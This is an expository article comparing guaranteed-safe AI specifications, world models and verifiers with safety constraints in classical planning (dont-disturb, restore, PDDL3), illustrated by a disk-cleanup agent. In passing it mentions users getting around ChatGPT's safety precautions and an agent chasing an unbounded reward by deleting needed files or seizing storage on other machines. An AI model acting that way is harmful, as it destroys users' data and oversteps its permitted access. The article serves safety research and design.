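# Guaranteed-safe AI specifications compared with classical planning constraints

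## What the two practices are and what they have in common

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee. People write a formal safety specification of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. They also build or train a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A verifier then establishes, by proof or a reliable bound, how far the system meets the specification in that model. The name comes from a 2024 position paper.

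Automated planning is a much older branch of artificial intelligence. Its programs, called planners, compute a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. A classical planner starts from a known state and uses a model in which each action's effects are fixed and fully listed. Safety came up early in this field because a program that searches for any plan that reaches the goal will choose a destructive plan as readily as a harmless one. Since the 1990s, planning researchers have written safety constraints into the languages used to specify planning problems.

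Both practices therefore need a written condition, a model and a check. They share a weakness because the check covers only what the condition mentions and what the model contains.

### A software agent and a full disk

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a user who orders a software agent to bring disk use below 90%. The agent succeeds, but the user then discovers that it deleted irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of typeset documents) without first copying them to tape. The agent's reasoning contained no error, since deleting files lowers disk use and the user had asked for nothing else.

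In planning, a *state* is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. In the example, paper.tex is a file, no tape holds a copy of it, and the disk is too full. An *action* is a step, such as the Unix command "rm paper.tex", which deletes that file. Its *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can run (the file has to exist), and its *effects* are the facts it changes (paper.tex is no longer a file). The *goal* is a condition on the final state, here disk use below 90%. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to the goal, where each action's preconditions hold when it runs. The *planning model* is the description of states, actions, preconditions and effects that the planner searches over.

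A planner whose only goal is to free disk space can validly delete paper.tex at once or copy it to tape first, and deleting it at once is the shorter plan. Weld and Etzioni's remedy is the dont-disturb constraint, which forbids any action that makes a stated condition false where it was true at the start. Here the condition is that each file either still exists or has a copy on tape, so the agent may delete paper.tex only after copying it. If the agent has no safe way to free the space, it should refuse the order, since the constraint outranks the goal.

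A plan that obeys the rule in the model protects real files only if the model is right. Weld and Etzioni take over the standard assumptions of classical planning and state them openly:

- The agent has complete and correct knowledge of the start state. It knows, for every file, whether a tape holds a copy.
- The agent is the only cause of change. No colleague saves a new draft between the copying and the deletion.
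- Actions are indivisible. A copy to tape cannot stop halfway.
- Effects are deterministic and completely predictable. Each run of "rm paper.tex" removes that file and does exactly what its description lists.

Weld and Etzioni also restrict the notation. The model contains simple facts about named things but no general laws from which further facts would follow, so the description of each action must list every change the action makes. In the textbook example of toy blocks, the description of moving block A off block B must state both that A is no longer on B and that the top of B is now clear, although anyone can infer the second fact from the first. Weld and Etzioni call this practice unpalatable but standard. It affects safety because if deleting a file also breaks a program that reads it, and the modeller left that effect out, the planner does not take it into account.

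They accepted these limits for speed. A more general logic would have let the agent prove each action harmless before taking it, but they judged such proofs computationally intractable. They did not claim to have found the right formalisation of harm. One question they left open was how to weaken the assumptions of a static world and complete information, neither of which holds on an ordinary shared computer.

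### The 2024 definition

Thirty years later, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave the newer family its name in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had each been pursuing a version of the idea. They argue that tests can expose a failure but cannot rule out failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, they note, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. For the most dangerous systems, they therefore call for the sort of evidence already required for aircraft and nuclear plants.

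The definition says that a guaranteed-safe system has a quantitative safety guarantee, which a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce together, and it sets three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. In the disk example, somebody has to decide how small a chance of losing a file is small enough, and the agent's developer may not be the right person.
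2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof that a violation never happens, an upper bound on its probability, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation grows.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible it should be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it allows at least every behaviour the real system can show, and possibly more.

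The newer definition differs most from Weld and Etzioni's 1994 paper on the third criterion. The paper assumes that nobody else touches the disk, whereas the newer definition requires the modeller to account for a colleague who might also use it, a failing tape drive and an interrupted copy.

An appendix to the paper restates the definition in symbols. A *policy* π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact probabilities. A specification ψ assigns each policy and model a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed-safe system is the tuple ⟨π, *m*, ψ, *V*⟩, provided the verifier's result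 lies in a permissible range. For the disk agent, ψ might be the probability that no file without a backup disappears within a year, taken over the least favourable distributions the model allows, and the permissible range might be 0.9999 and above.

A classical plan with a dont-disturb constraint fits into the same tuple as a special case. The policy is a fixed list of actions, and the model returns a single next state with certainty. The specification is 1 if the plan obeys the constraint and 0 otherwise, and only 1 is permissible. The 2024 definition thus has the same structure as safe planning but does not make the same assumptions about the world.

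The definition needs a world model because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, without one a verifier can check only specifications over inputs and outputs, whereas the desirable ones often relate inputs to outcomes. For example, a verifier can check the rule "never issue the command rm" just by looking at the commands the agent issues. But this rule forbids deleting files that are safely on tape, and it permits the agent to move another file on top of paper.tex, which also destroys the old contents. The user wants no file without a backup to be lost, and to check that, the verifier needs a description of what each command does and what the tape already holds. A world model is also needed for specifications that mention things no sensor measures, such as how a group of wise people would judge a result. The model need not be complete, only as detailed as the specification and the context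 of use require.

### The parts side by side

A *plan validator* is a program that checks a finished plan against the planning model to see whether it runs and meets its conditions. The *proposer* is the system that generates the plan, action or artefact to be checked.

| Part | Classical planning | Guaranteed-safe AI | In the disk example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written condition | Constraint | Safety specification | No file without a backup disappears |
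| Model | Planning model | World model | What each command does to files, tape and free space |
| Check | Planner or plan validator | Verifier | Whether a list of commands breaks the condition |
| Source of actions | Search algorithm | Proposer | Whatever produces the list of commands |

Dalrymple and colleagues trace the three-part architecture to the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1961, and do not claim that the architecture is new. They also describe automated planners as potentially "self-verifying", since a planner can generate plans that both reach a goal and satisfy a formal safety specification. However, they note that classical planners are limited to deterministic models with only true-or-false variables. Later planners handle chance and partial observation, but with correspondingly weaker guarantees.

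Two differences matter more for what follows. The planner builds the plan it guarantees, and Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each new action against every constraint before adding it. The verifier judges the output of another system, the proposer, and the guarantee does not depend on how the proposer arrived at its answer. The proposer can therefore be a neural network that nobody understands, which is a large part of the appeal. This separation also removes a protection that planning had, because a classical search algorithm has no information about the world beyond its model, while a modern proposer may have a great deal.

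The separation is practical because checking an answer can take far less computation than finding it. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, Ammann uses certificates to take advantage of this difference. A certificate is a mathematical object that implies that the specification holds, and a program can check its validity with little computation. An AI system finds the certificate, and people need to trust only the small program that checks it.

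The other difference is in the model. Planning models are small, and people write them by hand, action by action. The world models in the 2024 paper vary widely. For translating a program from one language to another, the model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. For an AI system that proposes ways to stabilise the climate, it is a model of the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, but they doubt that anyone could do so for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, where a machine would have to learn or generate the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act while building a symbolic abstraction of it for the verifier to use. A reader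 can go through a dozen hand-written actions in an afternoon and notice that one lacks an effect, but can't check a learned model this way unless its abstraction is both legible and faithful.

### Two meanings of "complete"

The word "complete" has two senses here, and confusing them makes guarantees seem stronger than they are. *Specification completeness* is the degree to which the specification covers everything its authors would count as harm. A *complete check* accepts everything that satisfies the specification in the model, whereas a *sound check* never accepts anything that violates the specification in the model.

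Suppose the disk agent empties paper.tex instead of deleting it. The file still exists, so the condition "each file still exists or has a copy on tape" remains true, and disk use falls. A check that is both sound and complete will correctly accept this plan. The user has lost the paper because the specification was incomplete.

If the check is incomplete, the planner may miss some harmless plans. The user might be told that the disk cannot be cleared safely when it can, but no files would be lost. Weld and Etzioni concede that their test, though sound, can be overly cautious in this way when an action still contains variables that the planner has not filled in. They believe that fixing this would take exponential time in the worst case.

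In *The Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) use a related engineering distinction between validation ("did I build the right system?") and verification ("did I build the system right?"). Mathematics can settle whether a check is complete, which is a question of verification, but no proof can settle whether a specification is complete, which is a question of validation, because what the specification must be compared with exists only in people's heads. Metz describes the same limit in *Cyber Defence*, a newspaper report on AI systems that verify software, noting that someone must first write the specification and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Better provers do not remove this limit. Ammann argues that as proofs grow in scale, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions.

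### From 1994 to 2026

After Weld and Etzioni's paper, safety conditions gradually entered the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard notation for planning models. Version 3 added trajectory constraints, which are conditions on the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. Guaranteed-safe AI developed separately, from proposals that researchers in verification, machine learning and AI safety published between 2020 and 2024. At the Bletchley Summit, the British government's 2023 AI safety meeting, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and David Dalrymple recognised how similar their agendas were, and they credit this as a key cause of the joint paper.

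Public funding began at about the same time. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its first thesis for a programme on mathematical guarantees in early 2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives a budget of £59 million, and the work is due to end in late 2027. In November 2025, the programme shifted towards a broader set of verification tools, as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains. Nora Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director.

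The *Singapore Consensus* came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It lists "guaranteed safety by design" as one of six research topics under the design and implementation of AI systems, alongside topics such as training data, robustness and honesty. The approach is therefore a recognised line of work, though not a favoured one. Song and colleagues write that nobody can give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems with current models and techniques. The same chapter opens its case for trustworthy systems with Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning that society will reject autonomous agents without credible means of making them safe.

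The most visible progress since then has been in software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. That autumn, a team at Google DeepMind completed a proof for the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the team's AI agents first wrote formal definitions of processor instructions, memory and Linux processes, and later generated 5.3 million lines of proof that the compiled program conforms to them. Clark Barrett, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, now co-leads a start-up that verifies software.

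These proofs are far larger than any in the planning literature, but the "world" in the Signal proof is a processor and an operating system. People designed both, and their rules can be written down almost as fully as the effects of "rm" could be in 1994. The proofs also concern programs, so they don't contradict the Singapore assessment, which was about the behaviour of the AI systems themselves.

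## How a safety condition is written down

The simplest way to protect a file in a planning model is to add a fact to the preconditions of the action that could destroy it. If the description of "rm" requires a tape copy of the file, the planner cannot delete paper.tex before copying it. This is probably also the most common way, though the evidence is indirect. Every planner handles preconditions, but most support little more than STRIPS, according to the guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*. STRIPS is a notation that lists preconditions and effects as facts and has no separate place for constraints. PDDL now has one, but the reference site planning.wiki rates its usage as low.

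An earlier version of PDDL also included safety constraints. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), including Weld, published the language's first manual, *PDDL*. According to *PDDL papers*, a list on the website of ICAPS, the field's main conference, the 1998 planning competition did not use these constraints, and the subset of PDDL for the 2000 competition left them out.

A precondition guards only one action. In the disk example, "mv" can move another file on top of paper.tex, and an editor can overwrite it. Each of these actions needs its own copy of the rule, and anyone who adds an action later must remember to include it. A precondition also looks the same whether it records a fact about the computer or a decision about safety. The real "rm" needs the file to exist but works without a backup, so an engineer who compares the model with the machine might take the backup precondition for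 a mistake and remove it.

### Dont-disturb and restore

The dont-disturb constraint of Weld and Etzioni states the condition once, for all actions. Their file rule reads:

dont-disturb( written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file) )

The sign ∨ means "or", and f stands for any name. To define when a plan obeys such a rule, let W₀ be the description of the start state and Wⱼ the description after the first j actions. A *substitution* θ puts names in place of the variables, for example paper.tex in place of f, and Cθ is the resulting instance of the condition C. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every j from 1 to n and every substitution θ:

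if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The sign ⊨ means "entails". The condition requires every instance that was true at the start to remain true after each step. If the planner has left the order of some actions open, every order it allows must meet this condition.

Later states are always compared with the start state. Weld and Etzioni illustrate this with a rule that all of a user's files should be protected from readers. If one file is already readable when the agent begins, the agent need not protect it, but it must not expose any others. The agent may also create a scratch file and delete it without a backup, because the file was neither on disk nor on tape at the start.

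This choice has a useful logical consequence. Someone who gives an agent twenty rules would like to know that the rules do not contradict each other. Dont-disturb constraints never do, whatever conditions they contain, since an agent that does nothing satisfies all of them. Earlier planning research had used behavioural constraints, which require a condition to be true over some stretch of time. To find out whether a set of those is consistent, one has to find out whether some state of affairs makes all the conditions true. That is the satisfiability problem of first-order logic, which no algorithm can solve in every case. (With a fixed, finite list of files the question becomes decidable, though it can still be expensive.)

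Weld and Etzioni give a deliberately contradictory example, dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". They call it perfectly legal and read it as an order never to change whether P is true of anything. Under their definition, however, the constraint forbids nothing, because a contradiction is never true at the start. They would need two constraints to express what they intend, one for P(x) and one for ¬P(x). The slip does not affect their result, but it shows how easily even a one-line rule can differ from what its writers meant.

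Consistency among the rules does not mean that the agent can do its job while obeying them, and the agent may still have to refuse. For less serious matters Weld and Etzioni offer a weaker constraint, *restore*, which applies only to the final state Wₙ. A plan satisfies restore(C) for a goal G if, for every substitution θ:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

In their example, restore(compressed(f)) lets an agent unpack mail files to search old mail, provided it packs them again before it finishes. If the user's order itself implies that a file should end up unpacked, the order takes precedence. The strict ranking is therefore dont-disturb first, then the goal, then restore.

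Restore would be the wrong choice for the file rule. An agent could delete paper.tex to free space, then create an empty file with the same name. The final state would contain a file called paper.tex, so the plan would count as tidy. Dont-disturb forbids this plan because the condition is false between the deletion and the creation of the new file.

### The ten operators of PDDL3

PDDL's present constraints come from *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005). Gerevini and Long wrote the language for the fifth International Planning Competition and were mainly concerned with the quality of plans. They mention safety only once, when they remark that a model may include constraints that are "not physical limitations" but that every valid plan must respect, such as legal rules and operating procedures. They put these constraints in a separate section, which solves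 the problem of the engineer and the backup precondition.

The operators belong to the tradition of *linear temporal logic*, which describes sequences of states with words such as "always" and "until". Planning is intractable in the worst case, and Bacchus and Kabanza (2000), in *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning*, had already used such formulas in their planner TLPlan to abandon plans early when their first steps looked unpromising. Gerevini and Long kept the operators' basic meaning but used them to express what the user wants from a plan.

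In the table, φ and ψ stand for conditions on a single state, and t stands for a time. In plans without durations, time is measured in steps.

| Operator | A plan satisfies it if | Example for the disk agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| at end φ | φ is true in the last state | Disk use ends below 90% |
| always φ | φ is true in every state, including the start | The system log is on the disk throughout |
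| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | At some point the tape holds every file |
| within t φ | φ is true in some state no later than t | Disk use falls below 90% within an hour |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | The tape goes into the drive only once |
| sometime-after φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | An open archive is closed sooner or later |
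| sometime-before φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | paper.tex goes missing only after a tape has held a copy |
| always-within t φ ψ | whenever φ is true, ψ is true at most t later | A disk above 95% falls below 90% within ten minutes |
| hold-during t₁ t₂ φ | φ is true from t₁ until t₂ | A shared folder stays readable during office hours |
| hold-after t φ | φ is true after t | The tape is out of the drive after six o'clock |

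A few of these are weaker than their names suggest. The sometime-before rule for paper.tex permits an agent to copy the file, wipe the tape, and then delete the file, because the copy only has to have existed once. For hold-after, Gerevini and Long say that φ must be true after time t, but *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that requires φ to be true in only one state after t. Hold-during is the better choice for keeping the tape out of the drive all night.

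The obvious way to write the file rule in PDDL3 is with "always":

`(always (forall (?f - name) (or (on-disk ?f) (on-tape ?f))))`

Suppose the start state contains three file names. The file paper.tex is only on disk, notes.tex is on both disk and tape, and thesis.tex is on neither because somebody deleted it last month. The "always" constraint is already false in the start state, so no plan can satisfy it, not even the empty one, and the planner reports that the task has no solution. The dont-disturb version does not apply to thesis.tex, whose instance was false at the start, but it still protects the other two files. The agent completes the task by copying paper.tex and then deleting the original.

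The trouble is not confined to careless users. PDDL fixes the list of objects in advance, so a file that the agent is supposed to create must be on the list before it exists, and it too breaks the "always" rule from the outset. The modeller can repair the rule by marking every name that is safe at the start with a permanent fact, (safe-at-start ?f), and requiring the condition only for those:

`(always (forall (?f - name) (implies (safe-at-start ?f) (or (on-disk ?f) (on-tape ?f)))))`

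This is the dont-disturb constraint in PDDL3's notation. The modeller now has to keep the marks correct, which Weld and Etzioni's definition does automatically.

Other rules have no direct form in PDDL3. Gerevini and Long do not allow one operator inside another, a restriction they adopted to make competitors' work easier. They mention, as a possible extension, an operator for conditions that must last for some minimum time once they become true. A rule that every new backup stays on tape for thirty days would need this operator. Marzal and colleagues add that a deadline cannot be measured from the moment a condition ends. The constraints also describe states, not actions, so they cannot directly express the rule "never issue the command rm". *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL* proposes an extension for rules about actions.

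### Hard constraints and preferences

Dont-disturb rules and the PDDL3 constraints above are *hard*, meaning that a plan that breaks one is invalid. Restore is weaker, since a planner that finds no way to clean up drops the cleanup goal and keeps the plan. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) studies one way to enforce PDDL3 constraints, which is to rewrite the problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it.

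PDDL3 also has *soft* constraints, or preferences. A plan can break a preference and still be valid, but doing so adds a penalty to its score, which the user sets as a weight. The competition concentrated on these preferences, as Gerevini and Long explain in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (2006).

A safety rule can easily end up as a preference, because the planner can then find a plan even when none satisfies the rule. Suppose a plan's score is the number of minutes it takes, plus 10 if it breaks the file rule, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest score. Deleting paper.tex takes one minute and copying it takes twelve. Deleting it at once scores 1 + 10 = 11, and copying it first scores 12 + 1 = 13, so the planner picks the plan that destroys the paper. Raising the penalty to 13 would save the paper, but the planner would again delete it without copying it if a slower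 tape drive made copying take more than 13 minutes.

The position of the word "preference" also affects how violations are counted. Gerevini and Long give the example of tourists who should all visit Paris. If the preference encloses the whole sentence "every tourist visits Paris", the count is 1 no matter how many tourists miss it. If the preference applies to each tourist separately, the count is the number who miss it. If the file rule is written the first way, an agent that has lost one file can lose all the others without increasing the count.

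Gerevini and Long concede that it is tricky to give a constraint priority over a running cost such as time or fuel, because its weight must exceed any cost that could arise, and nobody may know how large that is. They suggest squeezing the cost into a limited range. In the score

is-violated(C) + (1 − 1/total-time)

the part in brackets never reaches 1, so if every plan takes at least one unit of time, no saving of time can pay for a violation of C. Another solution is to rank the rules instead of weighting them. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority among them, in which each rule can have whatever notation suits it. The car's backup system would have a shorter rulebook of its own.

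### Eight levels of specification

On the guaranteed-safe side there is no standard notation comparable to PDDL. The formal definition accepts any function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to a policy and a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues instead sort specifications into eight levels, according to how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

- **Level 0.** There is no safety specification. The disk agent has its order and nothing else.
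- **Level 1.** A pool of human judges evaluates the system by intuition and preference.
- **Level 2.** The specification is in ordinary language ("don't lose anything important"), and an AI system that nobody can inspect interprets it.
- **Level 3.** People write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to express.
- **Level 4.** The specification is a logical formula, but some of its terms are neural networks that have learned what a human concept refers to.
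- **Level 5.** An AI system composes the specification from parts, and people audit every part.
- **Level 6.** People write specifications by hand for comprehensive safety properties, which takes substantial effort.
- **Level 7.** The specification completely encodes everything that humans might want, in all contexts.

The dont-disturb rule and the PDDL3 constraints belong at level 3, as would some of the modest applications that Dalrymple and colleagues recommend for the near term, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Specifications at levels 3 and 6 may use the same notation, but they differ in how much of the possible harm they cover. The scale also does not measure the chance of success. A finished rule at level 3 protects the files better than a level 6 specification that is still being debated.

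Specification writers can avoid some hard definitions by setting the rule for the whole system. For example, nobody can state formally when a self-driving car's image classifier has correctly recognised a pedestrian. It is much easier to state that the car should not hit anything, and this rule covers any classifier mistake that would cause a collision.

### Chance, alternatives and sets of runs

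A plan in classical planning produces one sequence of states, and a PDDL3 constraint is either true or false of that sequence. If the world model includes chance, the same policy can produce many sequences, some harmless and some not. Dalrymple and colleagues name three kinds of property that a specification can then include but reward functions typically cannot express: formulas of probabilistic temporal logic, counterfactual queries, and *hyperproperties*, which are properties of a set of runs taken together.

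A probabilistic temporal logic attaches a probability to a temporal condition. One that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest is probabilistic computation tree logic. Let "safe" mean that every file which was safe at the start is still on the disk or on a readable tape. With time in days, the file rule becomes:

P≥0.9999 ( always≤365 safe )

This is the bound given earlier for the disk agent, a chance of at least 0.9999 that "safe" stays true for a year. In a classical planning model every probability is 0 or 1, so the formula reduces to an "always" constraint with a time limit.

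The probabilistic rule can require precautions that the PDDL3 rule cannot. Suppose one tape in a thousand is unreadable. A single copy satisfies the PDDL3 rule, but an agent that deletes paper.tex after making one copy has a 0.999 chance of keeping the paper, which is too low for the probabilistic rule. With two copies that fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in a million, and the plan passes.

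As with preferences, the author has to decide what the number applies to. If a rule limits each file's chance of loss to 1 in 10,000, a disk with 10,000 files whose losses are independent can still have a 63% chance of losing at least one. The formula above limits the chance of losing any file, which is a much stronger requirement.

Such formulas can be nested, so an author can require that from every state the agent is likely to reach, there is a 99% chance of recovering a damaged file within a day. A simpler form uses only the probabilities of ever reaching certain states. For the disk agent, the safety rule is that the chance of reaching a state with a lost file must be at most 0.0001, and the task is that the chance of reaching a state with disk use below 90% must be at least 0.95.

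Counterfactual queries concern what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues use them in a tentative definition of harm, which builds on a *causal model*, a set of variables with equations that determine each variable from its causes. One variable is the outcome, and each possible outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also includes a default utility, which represents what is normal in the situation (choosing it is a problem of its own). An action then causes harm if two conditions hold:

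1. The actual outcome has a lower utility than the default.
2. Some alternative action would have led to an outcome with a higher utility than the actual one.

Suppose the outcome "paper kept" has a utility of 1, "paper lost" has 0.2, and the default is 0.9. The agent deletes paper.tex without making a copy. The deletion is harmful because 0.2 is below the default and copying the file first would have led to a utility of 1. If the disk was about to fail and the computer had no tape drive, the paper would have been lost whatever the agent did, so the deletion does no harm under this definition. A dont-disturb constraint still forbids the deletion, because the constraint depends only on the states along the plan, not on those that other plans would have produced. Dalrymple and colleagues regard the definition as a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be a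 challenge, "to put it mildly".

Confidentiality is a standard example of a hyperproperty. Suppose the disk agent sends a log of its work to an outside company, and the log must not reveal what is in the files. The rule has to compare runs, because no single log shows whether the agent obeys. If two runs start with the same file names and sizes but different contents, the two logs must be identical. PDDL3 cannot express this rule because it cannot refer to a second run.

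### Why a specification needs a ceiling

Much of the safety literature uses a reward function, which scores states or actions, to describe what an AI system should do. Safety specifications include some reward functions as a special case, but Dalrymple and colleagues exclude those without an upper limit because it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, "in order to relieve optimisation pressure". An agent that earns a point for every free gigabyte can still gain after it runs out of files that nobody needs, by deleting files that somebody does need or taking over storage on other machines. An agent that has to bring disk use below 90% can stop at 89%.

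An upper limit on a score does not by itself stop an agent from pursuing ever higher values. The score 1 − 1/(1 + gigabytes) always stays below 1, so every further gigabyte still improves it. Probabilities raise the same problem, since an agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the file rule will keep making copies to raise that chance from 0.9999 to 0.99999. The permissible range in the definition removes this incentive by treating every value above the threshold as equally good. Even then, the proposer may maximise some other quantity among the plans that pass, and the specification does not protect against the resulting side effects unless it covers them.

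Weld and Etzioni made the same choice thirty years earlier for a different reason. They decided against giving the agent a utility function because an agent that seeks the best plan may have to examine every plan. Their agent accepts any plan that reaches the goal and keeps the constraints. They also wanted a constraint called min-consume, which would require the agent to use as little as possible of a valuable resource, but they left it for later work because it would require searching for the best plan.

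### Predicates that a neural network defines

The user with the full disk does not care about every file. Temporary files can go, while irreplaceable ones must stay, and "irreplaceable" is hard to define. A rule that protects all names ending in ".tex" covers too much and too little. A specification at level 4 leaves the word in the formula and lets a neural network decide when it applies:

always, for every file f: if irreplaceable(f), then f is on disk or on tape

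The user labels a few thousand files as replaceable or not, and a network learns from these labels to score each file. The predicate irreplaceable(f) is true when the score exceeds a threshold. The rest of the formula keeps its ordinary logical meaning, so a reader can still see how the rule treats irreplaceable files. A specification could define "harm" in the same way, with a network that scores states of the world model.

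The guarantee then covers whatever the network classifies as irreplaceable. If the network classifies an unpublished manuscript as replaceable, the verifier can correctly prove that a plan to delete it meets the specification. The proof won't reveal the error, because the formula contains no other definition of "irreplaceable" to check the network against. A learned predicate also requires a more detailed world model than one that records only whether paper.tex is on disk or tape, because the network needs at least some of a file's contents to classify it. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to have several specifications, or a probability distribution over them. An author could train ten networks on labels from different people and protect a file if any of them classifies it as irreplaceable. This reduces the risk from one network's mistakes, but not from mistakes that all ten share.

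### The file rule in each notation

| Notation | A rule it can express | A rule it cannot express |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precondition | "rm" runs only on files with a tape copy | No action of any kind destroys a file without a copy |
| dont-disturb | No file that was safe at the start is lost at any step | A copy that the agent makes halfway through survives to the end |
| restore | Files that were compressed at the start are compressed at the end | No file stays unpacked for more than ten minutes |
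| PDDL3 constraint | An unpacked file is packed again within ten minutes | The chance of losing a file is below 1 in 10,000 |
| PDDL3 preference | Among valid plans, losing fewer files is better | A plan that loses a file is invalid |
| Probabilistic temporal logic | The chance of losing any file within a year is below 1 in 10,000 | The outgoing log is the same whatever the files contain |
| Formula with a neural predicate | No file that the network rates as irreplaceable is lost | No file that the user would call irreplaceable is lost, whatever the network's rating |

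Hard constraints fit the 2024 definition as a special case, but PDDL3's plan score may not. A score that adds up minutes or litres of fuel has no upper limit, so it cannot serve as a safety specification unless its author maps it to a fixed range or replaces it with a threshold.

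## How actions are checked against the condition

A planner can apply a safety condition while it builds a plan, or a separate program can inspect the finished plan. Weld and Etzioni's planner applies the condition during planning. It adds an action whenever the plan still lacks something it needs. If the disk is too full, for instance, it looks for an action that frees space and finds "rm paper.tex". Before adding this action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint.

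### Testing each new action

The comparison uses a function, violation(E, C), which takes an effect E and a condition C and returns the circumstances in which E would make C false. It returns "false" if E can never break C and "true" if it always does. If the condition is "P or Q" and the effect makes P false, the condition fails only when Q is also false, so the function returns ¬Q. For example, suppose the condition is that paper.tex exists as a file or has a copy on tape. The effect of "rm paper.tex" is that the file no longer exists, so the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape".

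Any result other than "false" means that the action threatens the constraint. The planner then has four possible responses:

- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the start state, the planner adds the action without further ado. An agent may delete its own scratch file this way, because that file did not exist at the start. But paper.tex did exist, so this response is not available.
- **Confront.** Some effects occur only under a condition. A clean-up command might delete a file only if the file carries a "temporary" mark, and the planner could use that command after making sure that paper.tex has no such mark. The effect of "rm" is unconditional, so there is nothing to confront.
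- **Evade.** The planner makes sure that the circumstances returned by the function will not hold after the action. Here paper.tex must be on tape once "rm" has run. Since "rm" does not write to tapes, the copy has to exist beforehand, so the planner adds it to the list of things the plan must achieve and finds the archiving action.
- **Refuse.** The planner drops "rm paper.tex" and looks for another way to free the space. If it finds none, the agent refuses the order.

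For the full disk, then, the planner can only archive the file first or refuse to delete it.

Each call to the function takes time proportional to the number of effects times the size of the constraint. "rm" has one effect and the file rule has two parts, so the planner makes two comparisons. The response takes additional time. To disavow an effect, for example, the planner has to look through the start state, while refusing an action takes a fixed amount of time. Weld and Etzioni found it harder to estimate how the constraints change the number of plans the planner must examine. Refusing an action removes a branch of the search, which may speed it up, but the planner may also have to search much deeper for a safe plan, or may never stop.

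The disavow rule, taken literally, has a gap. Suppose draft.tex is only on tape at the start. The agent copies it to the disk, wipes the tape and then deletes the file from the disk. The planner can add the wiping by evasion, because draft.tex is on the disk at that moment. It can add the deletion by disavowal, because draft.tex was not on the disk at the start. The condition "on disk or on tape" was true of the draft at the start and is now false, so the plan breaks the dont-disturb constraint as Weld and Etzioni define it. The planner should check whether the whole condition was false at the start, not whether the effect was already true. Weld and Etzioni use this test for restore constraints. The gap is easy to close, but it shows that a planner's safety check can contain mistakes like any other code.

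The planner checks restore constraints less strictly. It first finds a safe plan without considering tidiness, then adds a clean-up goal for each mess the plan's actions make. If either of two actions could have reached the goal and the first phase chose the one that makes an irreversible mess, the second phase does not revisit that choice. Revisiting it could mean trying every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they investigated, since most actions in software and in kitchens are reversible.

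### Compiling constraints away

A compiler leaves the planner unchanged and rewrites the problem as one that has no trajectory constraints but has the same solutions.

The main tool is *regression*. The regression of a condition through an action is the weakest condition that must hold before the action if the original condition is to hold afterwards. To compute it, the compiler replaces each fact p in the condition with:

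(the action makes p true) ∨ (p is true already ∧ the action does not make p false)

Take the rule that paper.tex must always be on disk or on tape, and the action "rm f", where f can be any file. The action never changes what is on tape, so on-tape(paper.tex) stays as it is. It removes paper.tex from the disk only if f is paper.tex, so on-disk(paper.tex) becomes "on-disk(paper.tex) and f ≠ paper.tex". The whole condition turns into:

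(on-disk(paper.tex) ∧ f ≠ paper.tex) ∨ on-tape(paper.tex)

The compiler adds this formula to the preconditions of "rm". The planner can now delete any other file, but it can delete paper.tex only if the tape holds a copy. The compiler derives the right precondition for every action in the model, including "mv" and the editor, so nobody has to add the rule to each action by hand.

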